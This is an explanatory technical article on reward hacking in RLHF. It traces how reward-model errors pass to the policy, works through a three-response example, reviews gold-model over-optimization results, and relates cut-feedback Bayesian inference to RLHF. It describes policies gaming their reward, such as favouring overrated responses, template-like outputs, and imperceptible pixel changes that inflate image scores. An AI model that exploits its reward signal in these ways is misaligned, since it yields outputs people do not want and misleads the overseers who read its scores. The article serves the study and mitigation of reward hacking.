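# Limiting how reward-model errors reach the policy in reinforcement learning from human feedback

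## How a reward model's mistakes reach the policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for success, such as summarizing a text well or giving a helpful answer. People cannot judge every output that training produces, so developers collect a limited number of judgements and fit a second network, the reward model, to predict them. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The language model, seen as a probability distribution over outputs, is called the policy.

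Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first became popular for training simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without a hand-written reward function (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, *RLHF Deciphered*, 2024), and developers later applied it to language models. Its weakness is that the reward model only predicts human judgement, and some of its predictions are wrong. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) documents a reward model that had come to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy trained against such a model will apologize more, even when nobody wants an apology. Researchers call it reward hacking, or reward over-optimization, when the reward model's score (the proxy reward) keeps rising while the human judgement it is meant to predict (the true reward) stalls or falls. Which countermeasures can work depends on how the error passes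 from the reward model to the policy.

### From preferences to a policy

RLHF usually starts from a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. They keep a frozen copy of it, the reference policy π_ref. For a prompt x they sample two responses from this model and ask a person which is better. To turn such choices into scores, they assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, under which the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

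P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 1 means a 73% chance of preference, a gap of 3 a 95% chance. Training the reward model then means minimizing the loss

L = −E[log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))],

where y_w is the response the person chose and y_l the one they rejected. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. More important for what follows, the average runs over pairs that the reference policy produced, so a kind of response that this policy almost never writes has almost no weight in the loss.

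Chaudhari and colleagues observe that, in Bayesian terms, fitting the reward model means finding the single most probable setting of its parameters given the comparisons. Other settings may fit the same comparisons nearly as well but score unusual responses differently. The next stage of training receives only the one setting, with no information about these differences. By contrast, a cut posterior in Bayesian statistics carries uncertainty from one part of a model to the next without letting the later part affect the earlier one.

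That next stage adjusts the policy π to maximize

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

with y sampled from π. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The weight β sets the price of moving away, so a small β allows more movement. The best possible policy has a closed form:

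π∗(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes a line. Substituting π∗ into the objective gives J(π) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π∗). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative, so J is largest when π equals π∗.

Real training only approaches this optimum, but the formula shows how a reward-model error changes it. If the reward model overrates a response by e, that response's weight relative to all the others grows by a factor of exp(e/β), so a larger β reduces the effect of the error.

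### Three responses and one bad score

In this example, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1. The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a score of 3. The closed form then gives these policies.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
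| Reference | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Optimum for the reward model, β = 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| Optimum for the reward model, β = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 1.87 | 0.05 |
| Optimum for the true reward, β = 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.0003 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

At β = 1 the policy has improved a little, because the gain from type A responses outweighs the loss from C rising to 9% of outputs. At β = 0.5 the proxy reward has nearly doubled again, but C makes up 46% of outputs and almost all of the true reward is gone. With correct scores, the true reward at the same β would have been 0.92, so letting the policy move further did no harm by itself. With the flawed scores, the true reward peaks at about 0.67, near β = 1.5, and falls to −0.96 by β = 0.25.

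The two middle rows also satisfy Skalse and colleagues' formal definition of reward hacking, which *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) restates. Under this definition, a proxy and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the expected value of the proxy and lowers that of the true reward.

An ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal the fault. Among pairs of different responses drawn from the reference policy, 96 in 100 compare A with B, which the reward model orders correctly. Among such pairs drawn from the β = 0.5 policy, the same reward model orders only 8 in 100 correctly.

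### Four routes for an error

**The score as a number.** In ordinary RLHF the policy samples a response, the reward model scores it, and the optimizer raises or lowers the probability of that response accordingly. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the update, a policy gradient, as

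∇J = E[(r(x,y) − b(x))·∇log π(y|x)].

The term in brackets is the advantage, which is the score minus a baseline b(x). The formula differentiates only log π. The reward model scores the response as a finished string of discrete tokens, and the formula has no term for how that score would change if the text changed.

Much of current practice uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) takes its baseline from a separate learned network, the value model, and clips each update so that the policy cannot move far in one step. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that the value model can be as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. A variant called Dr.GRPO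 omits the division.

When PPO or GRPO is run in the usual way against a separate, frozen reward model, the reward model's errors reach the policy only through the numerical score. A stop-gradient passes a value forward unchanged but lets no derivative back through it. Applying one to the reward model here changes nothing, because the formula contains no derivative of r. In this setting, "gradient flow" from the reward model to the policy can only mean the score's influence on the size and direction of the update.

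Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stress that the sign of the advantage decides whether a response becomes more or less likely, and they assume that flipped signs are a frequent cause of reward hacking. One wrong score can flip the signs of several advantages. Suppose a group of four contains response A twice, B once and C once. The true rewards average 0.25, so the correct advantages are +0.75 for each A, −0.25 for B and −1.25 for C. The reward model's scores average 1.25, which changes the advantages to −0.25 for each A, −1.25 for B and +1.75 for C. The update now makes A less likely, although the reward model scored A correctly, because the inflated score for C raised the baseline.

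This seldom happens early in training. A group of 16 responses from the reference policy contains C about 15% of the time, and updates from the other groups are sound. But each time C appears, the update makes it more likely to appear again.

An image generator produces continuous pixel values, and a reward model for images is a differentiable function of them. Developers can therefore backpropagate the gradient of the score through the pixels into the generator's parameters. Training is then affected by errors in the reward model's gradient as well as errors in its scores. A reward model may score every sampled image correctly and still have a gradient that leads towards images it overrates. Applying a stop-gradient to the whole reward model would remove the training signal in this kind of training.

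**Shared parameters.** A developer may attach the scoring layer to the policy's own network, or let the reward model read the policy's internal activations. The system in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* reads the activations so that the scoring can adapt as the policy changes. In either design, updating the policy can change the scores, and where the two networks share weights, updating the reward model also changes the policy. By contrast, Ono and colleagues build the policy and the reward model as separate copies of the same base model, so training one does not change the other.

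**Policy outputs as training data.** Developers sometimes collect new judgements on the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model on them. Ackermann and colleagues list this as one way to keep the reward accurate. The new labels can correct a response's mistaken score once that response has become common, but they also make the reward model's training data depend on what the earlier reward model encouraged.

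### The gold-model experiments of 2022

The classic evidence that the rise and fall in the three-response example also happens in large networks comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring true reward throughout training would have required a great many human labels, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred, and held back a tenth of the pairs for validation. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the outputs with both the proxy and gold models.

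The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on climbing. Gao and colleagues measured the distance travelled as d = √KL(π‖π_init), where π_init is the policy before reinforcement learning, and fitted the gold score under PPO with

R(d) = d·(a − b·log d).

The three researchers write a and b as α and β, but this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to the starting score at d = exp(a/b), which is about 2.7 times the peak's distance, or 7.4 times its KL divergence. The researchers acknowledge that the formula cannot hold very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite. For best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n responses without changing the policy, the fitted formula was d·(a − b·d). They chose that form using data up to n = 1,000 before testing it at n = 60,000.

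Larger reward models helped. Under PPO, the coefficient b, which governs the decline, shrank smoothly as the reward model grew, while a hardly changed. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

Most of these runs used no KL penalty. Adding one did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, but stopped the policy earlier on the same curve. The researchers warned that this result could be sensitive to hyperparameters. Their warning matters because later methods often use the penalty as their baseline.

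Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold score mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. In their example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop being better at lengths beyond it. Response C is a small example of the same failure. Random noise in the scores does not explain the decline. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, some of the gain in proxy score would come from noise, but the expected gold score would still rise with the proxy.

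A gold model can be used to measure how a proxy departs from its labels, but not how those labels depart from what people want.

*(N, K)-Puzzle* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the reinforcement learning itself could be at fault, using arithmetic puzzles whose answers a program can check exactly. PPO with the exact reward kept improving a small GPT-2-style model for as long as training ran. When a learned reward model replaced the exact reward, accuracy rose for about 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level, as the policy moved to a kind of response that was absent from the reward model's training data.

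### Measurements from 2026

The pattern still holds with newer models and algorithms, though its severity varies a lot. Ono and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with Dr.GRPO and a KL penalty of β = 0.01. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then collapsed, while the proxy reward kept rising. Over the same period, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current responses fell towards 50%, the level of random guessing.

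A policy can fall from its peak and still end better than it began. In that summarization setting, the win rate against human-written summaries was 15.7% before reinforcement learning and 21.0% at the end. A 3-billion-parameter policy on the same task went from 35.6% to 89.9%. With the same algorithm, both policies tested on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, ended worse than they began, falling from 47.9% to 42.3% and from 37.8% to 26.9%. Results there varied by four to five points between random seeds.

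Scoring mistakes can also reach the policy when the scorer is a general-purpose language model rather than a reward model fitted to preferences. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical questions, using such a scorer to grade each answer against a list of criteria. On a separate medical benchmark, a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. If the stronger judge were merely too strict by a fixed amount, its scores would be lower throughout, but they would not fall as the training judge's scores rose. The researchers concede that the decline could occur if the stronger judge's errors changed along with the policy, so they examined the answers themselves and found increasingly uniform, template-like text.

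A reward model that scores better on a test can still produce a worse policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges of creative writing that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer at once. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold evaluator at every size tested. Both kinds were then used in online direct preference optimization, where the judge's verdict decides which of two new responses to make more likely. The judges that answered at once produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, and one policy trained with a reasoning judge fell from a gold Elo rating (a score computed from pairwise wins) of 803 to 501. The two kinds of judge also had different training objectives, so the result doesn't establish that reasoning itself was the cause. But accuracy on a fixed set of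 stories was a poor predictor of policy quality once training began to change the policy's responses, as the three-response example would suggest.

How far a policy can safely move depends on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a ceiling on the true gain that grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Past K ≈ log M, further movement brings no more true reward and risks losing some. The paper's experiments, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, closely fit the predicted dependence on M, but they selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy rather than training one. Between the smallest and largest datasets, 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M only doubles, so on this account five hundred times as many labels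 justify about twice the KL budget.

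## Cutting feedback between the reward model and the policy

Ordinary RLHF fits a reward model and then treats it as known while training the policy. Statisticians, who also build analyses in stages, have studied what an analyst loses by passing an estimate forward without its uncertainty, and what can go wrong when a later stage can revise an earlier one. To prevent the second problem, they cut the feedback from the later stage to the earlier one. No published method appears to compute a cut posterior for RLHF. The results below come from the statistical literature on cutting feedback, and applying them to RLHF is an extrapolation except where a source is named.

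### Two modules with a shared parameter

Most of the theory concerns a two-module system described by Plummer (2015) and reviewed in *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* (Nott, Drovandi and Frazier, 2023). The first module models data z with a parameter φ, and the second models data w with both φ and its own parameter, η. The analyst trusts the first module but suspects the second.

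*Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* (Frazier and Nott, 2023) revisits Plummer's example of cervical cancer in 13 countries. Surveys in each country give the number of women who carry high-risk human papillomavirus (HPV), and φ is the list of true prevalences. A second source gives cancer cases per woman-year, and η describes a line relating the logarithm of the cancer rate to HPV prevalence. The line fits badly. A full Bayesian analysis improves the fit both by changing η and by moving the prevalences away from what the surveys found. The slope then relates cancer to distorted prevalences, so it is of little use.

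The full posterior factorizes as

p(φ,η|z,w) = p(φ|z,w)·p(η|φ,w), with p(φ|z,w) ∝ p(φ|z)·p(w|φ).

The last factor is the feedback term, p(w|φ) = ∫p(w|φ,η)·p(η|φ)dη. It measures how well the second module fits w when the shared parameter is φ, and w affects beliefs about φ only through this term.

A plug-in analysis, also called two-step, takes a single best estimate φ̂ from z and reports

p(η|φ̂,w).

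The cut posterior drops the feedback term and keeps everything else:

p_cut(φ,η|z,w) = p(φ|z)·p(η|φ,w).

To sample from it, an analyst draws φ using only the trusted data, then draws η given that φ. Repeating this carries the uncertainty about φ into the conclusions about η without letting w influence φ.

The semi-modular posterior, which Carmona and Nicholls proposed in 2020, lets part of the feedback through. It replaces p(φ|z,w) with

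p_γ(φ|z,w) ∝ p(φ|z)·∫p(w|φ,η̃)^γ·p(η̃|φ)dη̃

and again multiplies by p(η|φ,w). The variable η̃ is a stand-in for η, used only while learning about φ. With γ = 0 the integral equals 1 and the result is the cut posterior. With γ = 1 it is the full posterior.

The cut posterior doesn't follow from applying Bayes' theorem to the joint model. *A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference* (Liu and Goudie, 2024) instead justifies it as the distribution closest to the joint posterior in KL divergence among all those that block the feedback. The framework also covers models with more than two modules, but it still needs an ordering that specifies which modules may influence which.

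### When cutting helps and what it costs

Cutting helps when the second module is wrong enough to distort the estimate of φ. Nott and colleagues demonstrate this with 100 simulated groups of ten observations. The first module estimates the spread within each group, and the second assumes that the group averages follow a normal distribution. They set one group's average at 10, while the others typically lay within a few units of zero. In the full posterior, this outlier distorted the estimate of the spread within its own group, even though that spread does not depend on the group's average. Over a hundred repetitions, the cut posterior estimated the spread more accurately.

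Cutting feedback discards all the information about φ in the second module's data, which may be considerable even when that module is slightly wrong. Frazier and Nott gave the first formal account of the trade-off between losing this information and avoiding bias from the second module. If the second module is badly wrong, the cut posterior is clearly the better choice, because as the data grow it concentrates on the true value of φ while the full posterior concentrates elsewhere. To study the harder cases, Frazier and Nott let the error in the second module shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the number of observations n grows. The bias it causes then stays about as large as the random error, and the analyst cannot reliably choose between the posteriors with any standard test.

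In this setting the full posterior's estimate of φ has the smallest possible variance, but a bias of unknown size. The cut posterior's estimate has no bias in large samples and a variance at least as large. For a single parameter, call the bias b and the two variances V_full and V_cut. The expected squared errors are b² + V_full and V_cut, so cutting gives the better estimate when

b² > V_cut − V_full.

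The analyst can estimate the right-hand side but does not observe b. Only the cut posterior's credible intervals for φ contain the true value at their stated rate. The cut posterior's estimate of η can still be biased.

Since one estimate has less bias and the other less variance, a mixture can beat both. Frazier and Nott use a different semi-modular posterior from Carmona and Nicholls: a weighted average, (1−ω)·p(φ|z) + ω·p(φ|z,w). For one parameter their weight is

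ω = min{1, (V_cut − V_full)/(φ̂_cut − φ̂_full)²},

with V now standing for the two posterior variances. When the two estimates lie far apart, the likely reason is bias, and the weight moves to the cut posterior.

They tried this on the problem of estimating a mean from 100 trustworthy observations and 1,000 suspect ones, varying the share of errors drawn from a distribution centred below zero from 0 to 90%. The full posterior had a smaller squared error than the cut posterior when contamination was low, and a larger one when it was high. The mixture beat the cut posterior in every case, though barely in one dimension at the highest contamination. Frazier and Nott also prove, under regularity conditions, that estimates from the cut posterior are inadmissible, meaning some other estimator is never worse and sometimes better. So the statistical literature does not support cutting as a general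 rule. But a partial cut requires choosing γ or ω, and Nott and colleagues describe how best to choose γ as an open question.

### Two-step, cut and joint inference compared

Lipman and Rodriguez (2024), in *On Data Analysis Pipelines and Modular Bayesian Modeling*, compare all three kinds of inference in a pipeline. Unlike Plummer's system, theirs has only one set of observations. The first module estimates hidden quantities from it, and the second treats those quantities as if they were data.

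Their first example has two linear regressions, one feeding the other, with known noise levels, so the answers have exact formulas. For a single coefficient, let s² be the variance from the first stage and t² the variance from the second. The cut and joint posteriors both have variance s² + t². The two-step analysis gives only t², because it treats the first estimate as exact. If s² and t² are equal, its intervals are about 30% too narrow. When s² is very small, the three analyses agree.

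The two-step and cut analyses give the same point estimate, which does not depend on the assumed ratio of the noise levels. The joint analysis gives a more precise estimate if that ratio is right, but its estimate can be less precise than theirs if the ratio is far off. Unlike the point estimate, the variance that the cut analysis reports, s² + t², depends on both assumed noise levels.

The second example uses votes in the U.S. House of Representatives from 1973 to 2014. The first module estimates which members reveal the same preferences on procedural votes as on the final passage of bills. The second models who these members are, using 21 variables such as party, age and the make-up of the district. For most of the 21 Houses, each analysis selected zero to five variables. For the 109th House, the joint analysis selected 17, while the two-step and cut analyses selected the same three. For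 that House and two others, the joint model estimated that belonging to the majority party multiplied the odds of consistent voting by more than 100.

Nobody knows which variables matter, so the example cannot prove that the joint model was wrong. Lipman and Rodriguez take the 17 variables as a sign of possible misspecification, which is reasonable given how the same model behaved elsewhere. The result from the linear case held only partly in this example, where the cut posterior often, but not always, spread its probability over more combinations of variables than the two-step posterior did.

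Another weakness of a two-step analysis is that someone must choose the point estimate. Lipman and Rodriguez classed a member as consistent when the probability exceeded 0.5. Thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75, which are just as easy to use, changed which variables the second stage selected, with no clear pattern. Passing on only the most probable reward model in RLHF is a choice of the same kind.

### Why cut posteriors are hard to compute

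Written out in full, the cut posterior is proportional to

p(z|φ)·p(φ)·p(w|φ,η)·p(η|φ)/p(w|φ).

Cutting feedback makes sampling harder. The usual way to sample from a complicated distribution is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which proposes small moves and accepts or rejects each one by comparing probabilities. Constant factors cancel in this comparison, but the denominator p(w|φ) does not, because it changes with φ, and it is an integral that rarely has a closed form. In the full posterior, the feedback term cancels this denominator.

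An early shortcut, built into the statistical package WinBUGS, was to run an ordinary sampler but leave out the suspect term when updating φ. Plummer found that if the sampler uses accept-or-reject steps, the distribution it converges to can depend on how it proposes moves. Two analysts with the same model and data could therefore get different answers because they used different proposal settings.

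Nested MCMC is valid but slow. The analyst draws many values of φ from the first module and runs a separate chain for η for each one. Because φ is fixed within each chain, the troublesome integral is constant and cancels. The House example used 200 steps of the second-stage sampler for each of 10,000 draws. The joint analysis still took longer, because its first stage, which requires the most computation, needed almost five times as many iterations. The second stage requires little computation in this example, but not in every pipeline. *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference* (Frazier and Nott, 2022) proposes replacing the inner chains with a normal approximation whose mean and variance change with φ. Other researchers fit a simpler distribution to the cut posterior by optimization.

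Developers can block feedback between two neural network modules without sampling. They train the first module on its own data, freeze it, and then train the second module on the first one's outputs. If the first module's parameters remain trainable, they can instead detach its outputs so that the second module's loss sends no gradient back. MOCA (2026), a neural network but not an RLHF system, implements a cut with staged training and gradient detachment. Blocking the gradient does not by itself produce a cut posterior, which also carries the first module's uncertainty forward. For that, the second module must receive several draws from the first module's posterior, or some other description of its spread. If it receives only a single value, the result is a plug-in estimate.

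### The same system in RLHF

To place RLHF in Plummer's system, let φ be the reward function and z the human comparisons. Let η be the response y to a prompt x, with the reference policy as its prior. The second module then needs data, w. In the tradition called control as inference, w is the statement that the output is good. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, write this statement as O = 1 and give it the probability

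p(O = 1|x,y,r) = exp(r/β),

after shifting all rewards so that the highest possible one is zero. Bayes' theorem then gives, for a known reward function,

p(y|x, r, O = 1) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x).

This is the optimal policy for RLHF with a KL penalty. Training a policy and conditioning on a good output lead to the same distribution.

A cut can be applied even though exp(r/β) is an exponentiated score rather than a true probability, because Frazier and Nott's 2022 paper defines cut posteriors for arbitrary loss functions in place of likelihoods. *Optimization-centric Cutting Feedback for Semiparametric Models* (Tan, Nott and Frazier, 2025) starts from the fact that, for a prior p and a loss R, the distribution q that minimizes λ·E_q[R] + KL(q‖p) is proportional to p·exp(−λR). Setting R = −r, λ = 1/β and p = π_ref gives the RLHF optimum.

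Ordinary RLHF is then a plug-in pipeline. If the reward model is frozen and shares no weights with the policy, it already implements the cut, because no information flows from the policy back to the reward model. However, it lacks the other part of the cut posterior, the uncertainty about φ.

Joint inference would supply this uncertainty, but it would also introduce feedback. The feedback term p(w|φ) is Z(x), the normalizing constant of the optimal policy. Since the best attainable value of the RLHF objective is J∗ = β·log Z(x), the joint model multiplies the belief in each reward function by exp(J∗/β). This gives more weight to reward functions under which high scores are easy to get. The extra weight comes entirely from conditioning on success, not from the comparisons.

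For a policy, the consequence is a higher score for uncertain responses. Hahami and colleagues average exp(r/β) over the uncertainty about r and ask which single score would lead to the same policy. They call it the effective reward:

r̃(x,y) = β·log E[exp(r(x,y)/β)].

It is never lower than the mean reward, because the exponential function is convex, so an upward error adds more to the average than an equal downward error takes away. If r is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes exactly

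r̃ = μ + σ²/(2β).

The bonus grows as β falls, and with a finite set of reward models the effective reward approaches their highest score. If three models score a response at 1, 3 and 5, the mean is 3, but the effective reward at β = 0.5 is 4.46. Hahami and colleagues describe this as the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward model when robustness is not a concern. Since RLHF does require robustness, they also derive a pessimistic counterpart that lowers the score instead. They do not make the comparison with cut inference.

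A cut would drop Z(x) from the beliefs about the reward function. The resulting policy is

π_cut(y|x) = E[π∗_φ(y|x)], with φ drawn from p(φ|z),

where π∗_φ is the optimal policy for the reward function φ. To respond to a prompt, such a system would draw a reward function at random from those the comparisons support and sample from the policy that is optimal for it.

The second module has no real data, because nobody has observed that the policy's output is good. Removing its influence on the reward function therefore loses no information, unlike a cut in statistics, and involves no trade-off between bias and variance. The trade-off would arise if w contained new human judgements of the policy's outputs, because these are observations and could correct the reward model.

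Computing π_cut exactly is infeasible for a language model because the nested scheme would need a separate reinforcement learning run for each draw of the reward function. For a single prompt, an approximation that takes less computation samples many responses from the reference policy, picks one reward model at random from an ensemble, and selects a response with probability proportional to exp(r/β) under that model. This would work only if the sample contained the responses that have high probability under the optimal policy, which becomes unlikely as β gets small.

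### Response C under three kinds of inference

The three-response example from the previous section shows how much these answers differ. The reward model scored C at 3, although C's true reward is −1. Suppose now that the belief about C's reward is a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. A and B have known rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 0.5.

| Inference | A | B | C | Believed mean reward of C | Expected true reward |
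|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Cut | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 3 | −0.01 |
| Joint | 0.0004 | 0.00003 | 0.9996 | 11 | −1.00 |

Under joint inference, the effective reward of C is 3 + 4/(2·0.5) = 7, and C gets almost all of the probability. Joint inference also changes the beliefs about C's reward. Before conditioning on a good output, a reward of 7 is about seven times less plausible than a reward of 3. But Z(x) is 1,358 times larger if the reward is 7, so afterwards 7 is 184 times more plausible than 3. The mean belief rises to about 11, four standard deviations above the mean based on the comparisons alone. Conditioning on good outputs for many prompts at once makes this shift larger. If the same uncertain quantity determined C's reward for two prompts, the mean would rise to about 19.

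The joint answer also depends on the common level of the rewards, which we cannot learn from comparisons. Suppose the reward of C is fixed at 3, and the rewards of A and B are uncertain instead, moving together with a standard deviation of 2. Every difference between rewards has the same distribution as before, so we cannot use comparisons to distinguish the two cases. Yet the effective rewards are now 5, 4 and 3, and the share of C drops from 99.96% to 0.03%. The plug-in and cut policies stay the same, because adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt does not change the optimal policy.

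The cut therefore avoids a serious fault of joint inference but does very little about the original problem. C still makes up almost half of the outputs, and the expected true reward is slightly lower than under the plug-in policy. The policies being averaged also differ widely. For 31% of the draws, the optimal policy produces C less than 10% of the time, and for 28% it produces C more than 90% of the time.

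Averaging policies can even make a doubtful response more common. If the mean belief about C were 0 instead of 3, with the same standard deviation, the plug-in policy would produce C 0.2% of the time, the cut policy 8% and the joint policy 86%. This happens because a policy trained on the average of several rewards is, after normalization, the geometric mean of the policies optimal for each reward, and a geometric mean is small if any of its factors is tiny. The cut policy is the arithmetic mean of those policies, so a few that strongly favour C are enough to make it common.

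This cut keeps the optimization of the policy from distorting the reward model, but errors in the reward model still reach the policy. Under the formula p(φ|z)·p(η|φ,w), the second module takes the first module's inferences as given, and the guarantees for cut posteriors assume that those inferences are sound. In reward hacking, the fault lies in the first module, the reward model. Tan and colleagues give a statistical example of the same failure. They combined a small reliable sample with a large biased one, but also gave the first module a bad prior for the quantity of interest. On their simulated data, the ordinary cut posterior was as misleading as the full one. They got better results by changing the first module to use a different measure of divergence, which weakened the influence of the prior.

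### Trusting the reference policy instead

The mathematics does not require the reward model to be the trusted module. Liu and Goudie discuss an epidemiological study in which a large dataset records only a rough substitute for each person's exposure, while a much smaller one records the actual exposure. They trust the smaller dataset because it was collected with more care. A developer might reason the same way about RLHF. The reference policy learned from example answers that people wrote or approved, while the reward model learned from quick choices between pairs of responses. If those choices seem less reliable than the example answers, the reference policy should be the trusted module instead.

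Now φ is the policy, z the demonstrations, η the reward function and w the comparisons. The cut posterior becomes

p(policy|demonstrations)·p(reward function|policy, comparisons).

If this feedback were cut completely, developers could still fit a reward model to the comparisons and use it to describe or monitor the policy, but the comparisons could not change the policy in any way. This rules out RLHF. It also rules out less obvious influences, such as choosing between training checkpoints by their reward, or sampling several responses and showing users the one that scores highest. Developers could still use supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations, but no other method.

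Reversing the cut in this way does block the reward model's errors, but it also discards useful information. In the three-response example, keeping the reference policy gives a true reward of 0.59, compared with 0.05 from optimizing the flawed reward at β = 0.5 and the 0.92 that correct scores would allow. The flawed reward model contains part of the missing information, since it correctly ranks A above B.

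Partial cuts are meant for this kind of situation, and RLHF already has one in its KL penalty. Raising the term exp(r/β) to a power γ gives exp(γr/β), which is the same as replacing β with β/γ. For a fixed reward model, the KL penalty therefore acts as the influence parameter in a semi-modular posterior. An infinite β is a complete cut, and lowering β gives the reward model more influence on the policy. If β = 0.5 counts as full influence, the best β in the example, about 1.5, corresponds to γ = 1/3. As in Frazier and Nott's simulations, intermediate influence works better than a complete cut.

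Both settings also share the main difficulty. The best β was easy to find in the example because the true rewards were given, but a developer does not know them, just as a statistician does not observe the bias b. A single γ also weakens all the information from the reward model, including its correct ranking of A over B, to reduce the effect of one wrong score.

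## Stopping gradients in differentiable and shared networks

A stop-gradient has an effect only where a gradient would otherwise flow. In ordinary RLHF for language models, no gradient flows from the reward model to the policy. Gradients do flow when developers train an image or video generator by differentiating through the reward model, and they can also flow when the policy and the reward model share parameters.

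### The chain rule through an image generator

Most image generators are diffusion models. Sampling begins with random noise, x_T, and a neural network removes some of the noise in each of T steps until a finished image, x₀, remains. Write one step as x_{t−1} = φ_t(x_t; θ), where θ stands for the network's parameters. Every step uses the same θ. For a differentiable reward model r, the chain rule gives

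∇_θ r(x₀) = ∇r(x₀)·[∂φ₁/∂θ + J₁·∂φ₂/∂θ + J₁J₂·∂φ₃/∂θ + … + J₁⋯J_{T−1}·∂φ_T/∂θ], where J_t = ∂φ_t/∂x_t.

The factor ∇r(x₀) measures how the score changes with each pixel. Each term in the brackets corresponds to one denoising step, starting with the one that produces the finished image.

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) presents DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning), which computes the whole sum. Its variant DRaFT-K applies a stop-gradient to x_K, the image with K steps still to go, and so keeps only the first K terms. An older method, ReFL (reward feedback learning), picks a random step t near the end of sampling and applies the stop-gradient to x_t. It then estimates the finished image from x_t with a single call of the network, and the reward model scores that estimate, so the derivative passes through only one call. In the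 version Clark and colleagues tested, t came from the last 20 of 50 steps. If ReFL always chose the last step, it would be identical to DRaFT-1.

All these methods apply the stop-gradient to a partially denoised image, not to the reward model, so the reward model's derivative still multiplies every remaining term in the gradient. Truncation determines which denoising steps receive that derivative but does not correct errors in it.

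### Why the derivative leads to the reward model's mistakes

Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward plus an error e. The gradient of the score is then the gradient of the true reward plus ∇e, and training follows both terms. Fitting a reward model to comparisons constrains its scores on the images in the dataset but hardly constrains its slope in the directions between them, so e can be tiny on every image in a test set even where ∇e is large.

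The number of pixels makes this worse. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values between 0 and 1. Suppose the error has a slope of only 0.001, positive or negative, with respect to each value. Changing every value by 0.004 (about one of 256 brightness levels) in the direction that increases the error raises the score by 3.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the changed image then has a 96% chance of being preferred to the original, even though nobody can see the difference. Random changes of the same size would typically move the score by 0.0035, nearly 900 times less.

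Clark and colleagues deliberately produced errors of this general kind by using an image classifier as the reward. They fine-tuned the generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 until the classifier labelled images generated from prompts for one animal as a different animal. When the target label was "cat", the mice in the images kept their shape but gained cat-like textures.

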